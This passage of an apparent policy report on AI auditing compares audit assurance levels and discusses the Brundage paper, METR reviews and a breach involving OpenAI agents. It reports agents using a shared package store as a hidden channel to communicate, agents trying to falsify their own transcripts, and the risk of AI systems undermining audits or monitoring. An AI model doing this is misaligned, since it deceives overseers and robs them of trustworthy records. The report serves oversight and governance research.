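| Access | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Some model internals; safety documents; records of computing use; staff in several departments | All models and training data; any process or decision | The same, with tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice |
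| Methods | Capability tests, limited red-teaming, interviews | Repeating some of the company's tests; checking that the tested model is the one in use | Constant monitoring; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Attested hardware; several independent teams; attacks on the verification tools themselves |
| Can detect | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
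| Can miss | Capabilities that are hard to draw out; any intentional concealment | Faults outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Sabotaged monitoring tools or hardware | Evasion methods that nobody foresaw |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as stated in January 2026 | Achievable now | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

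Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They concede that work at AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other professions' standards. They intend AAL-4 for cases where the parties deeply distrust each other, as they would in an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

The paper places METR's 2025 review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR staff contributed to the paper, but the placement seems fair because the review covered two similar models and relied heavily on the company's statements. All other placements here are inferences. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reports probably belong at AAL-1 too. The attacks on monitoring systems resemble one part of an AAL-2 audit.

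The Hugging Face investigation does not fit the AAL scale well. The investigators could not query the main model, which even AAL-1 normally allows, and they had only six days. But they spoke with nine researchers and tested whether their data was complete, which is more than AAL-1 requires. The scale also assumes the auditor is assessing a company's safety, while these investigators were reconstructing an incident.

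The stated readiness dates look optimistic. The date for AAL-2, mid-2026, has passed, and no published review clearly meets that level. Apollo Research's four-month pilot at OpenAI was long enough, but it may not have had enough access. That date also depended on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect company secrets, so AAL-2 may be feasible if companies agree to it. Early 2027 seems unrealistic for AAL-3, which requires funding from outside the company and a view of every major training run. Cryptographic proofs of training do not yet work at that scale.

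The cost estimates, which the paper calls very uncertain, may also be too low. METR's team used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days, excluding salaries, which is already within the estimated range for an entire AAL-1 audit. The incident produced an unusual amount of data, but auditors will increasingly have to examine the work of thousands of agents.

### Right about a part, wrong about the company

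More time and access will not help much if the auditor examines the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an abstraction error and distinguish four kinds. The Hugging Face breach illustrates several of them.

An auditor may examine a public model and miss a research prototype. METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, less than two weeks before the ExploitGym runs began. But according to OpenAI, a prototype it never intended to release mainly drove the breach. Evaluating Sol, however thoroughly, would not have shown how that prototype behaved.

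Configuration drift can make a model's test results out of date even if the model itself stays the same. For example, the results may no longer apply if the developer lets the model run code on the internet or changes the rules that decide which model handles a request. An auditor can confirm that the tested settings match those in use today, but needs continuous monitoring to detect later changes.

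A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts seems safe. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out when other software splits the task into harmless-looking steps. In the breach, the agents ran in separate environments and got ordinary software packages from a shared store. Each part had a legitimate purpose, but the store also gave the agents a way to communicate. Conversely, strong controls can make a risky model reasonably safe to use.

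A company may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring but leave its research systems and model weights poorly guarded. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those protections. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

As a remedy, the paper proposes auditing the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. The auditor would assess slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, review new models and serious incidents as they occur, and use software to monitor settings constantly.

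This also affects smaller companies. The CV-screening company rents the language model that writes its explanations, so an audit of its product is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model's supplier.

### Cost, speed and false comfort

An AAL-1 audit is a small expense for a large developer. Even $600,000 is 0.12% of $500 million, the yearly revenue above which most of SB 53's duties apply. The expense could be prohibitive for a start-up, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might abandon a product because of it. They would match the level of assurance to the risk. They also expect automation to lower some costs, though growing risks may justify spending the savings on more thorough audits.

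The speed of model releases is harder to deal with. By the time METR finished its ten-week review of Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic had already released newer models. Brundage and colleagues propose letting findings lapse when their assumptions fail, which would stop companies from relying on outdated results. But this works only if auditors can decide which changes matter, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on that. If every small update cancelled a finding, companies would rarely have a valid audit.

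An audit can also make people feel safer than they should. Many investors believe that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less. The assurance levels partly address this, because a report would have to state its level, its scope and anything it excluded. These disclosures will help regulators and insurers who read the report, but probably not customers who see only the word "audited".

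### Capture and deliberate deception

Auditors who depend on a company for access may go easy on it even if they take no fee. METR writes that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgements during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it is in little danger of running out of money, but it still depends on companies for access to their next models.

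Brundage and colleagues rely on their proposed independence rules, and wanted progress towards new payment models by the end of 2026. Under the Accord, by contrast, each company hires its own auditor. None of these measures would secure access for an auditor whose last report displeased the company, unless a law or a long-term contract guaranteed that access.

Deliberate deception is the most serious difficulty. Financial auditors have a poor record of detecting fraud, and an AI developer could easily hide something important, for example by switching off a safety feature after a test or carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should either state that they have not ruled out deception or get the much deeper access of the top two levels. They also suggest rewarding whistleblowers and requiring auditors to draw negative conclusions when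 a company refuses access without good reason. Auditors could adopt this last rule now because it needs no new technology.

A company's AI systems may deceive the auditor even if its staff are honest. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could carry out very sophisticated plans to undermine an audit. Six months later, agents at OpenAI were looking for ways to falsify their own transcripts. Their successes were crude, but future auditors will need logs that the audited systems cannot alter.

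### Should governments do this work?

A government could avoid several of these problems because it could give its investigators a legal right to evidence, and they would not need the company's goodwill to be invited back. After the Hugging Face breach, such investigators could have examined OpenAI's safeguards whether or not the company agreed.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and retain enough experts and keep up with new models. They also worry about giving one institution too much power over AI.

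The argument about expertise is weaker in some countries than in others. By the paper's own figures, the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR had at most about 50 employees and Apollo Research about 20. The British institute and its American counterpart have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But developers take part voluntarily, so government testers also depend on their cooperation.

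Private auditors could handle routine audits, which require many people and regular contact with the company. The case for a public investigator with legal powers is stronger for serious incidents, which are rarer and give the company more reason to limit what outsiders can ask. The investigator could still hire METR's staff for their technical skill, but OpenAI would no longer decide which questions they could answer.
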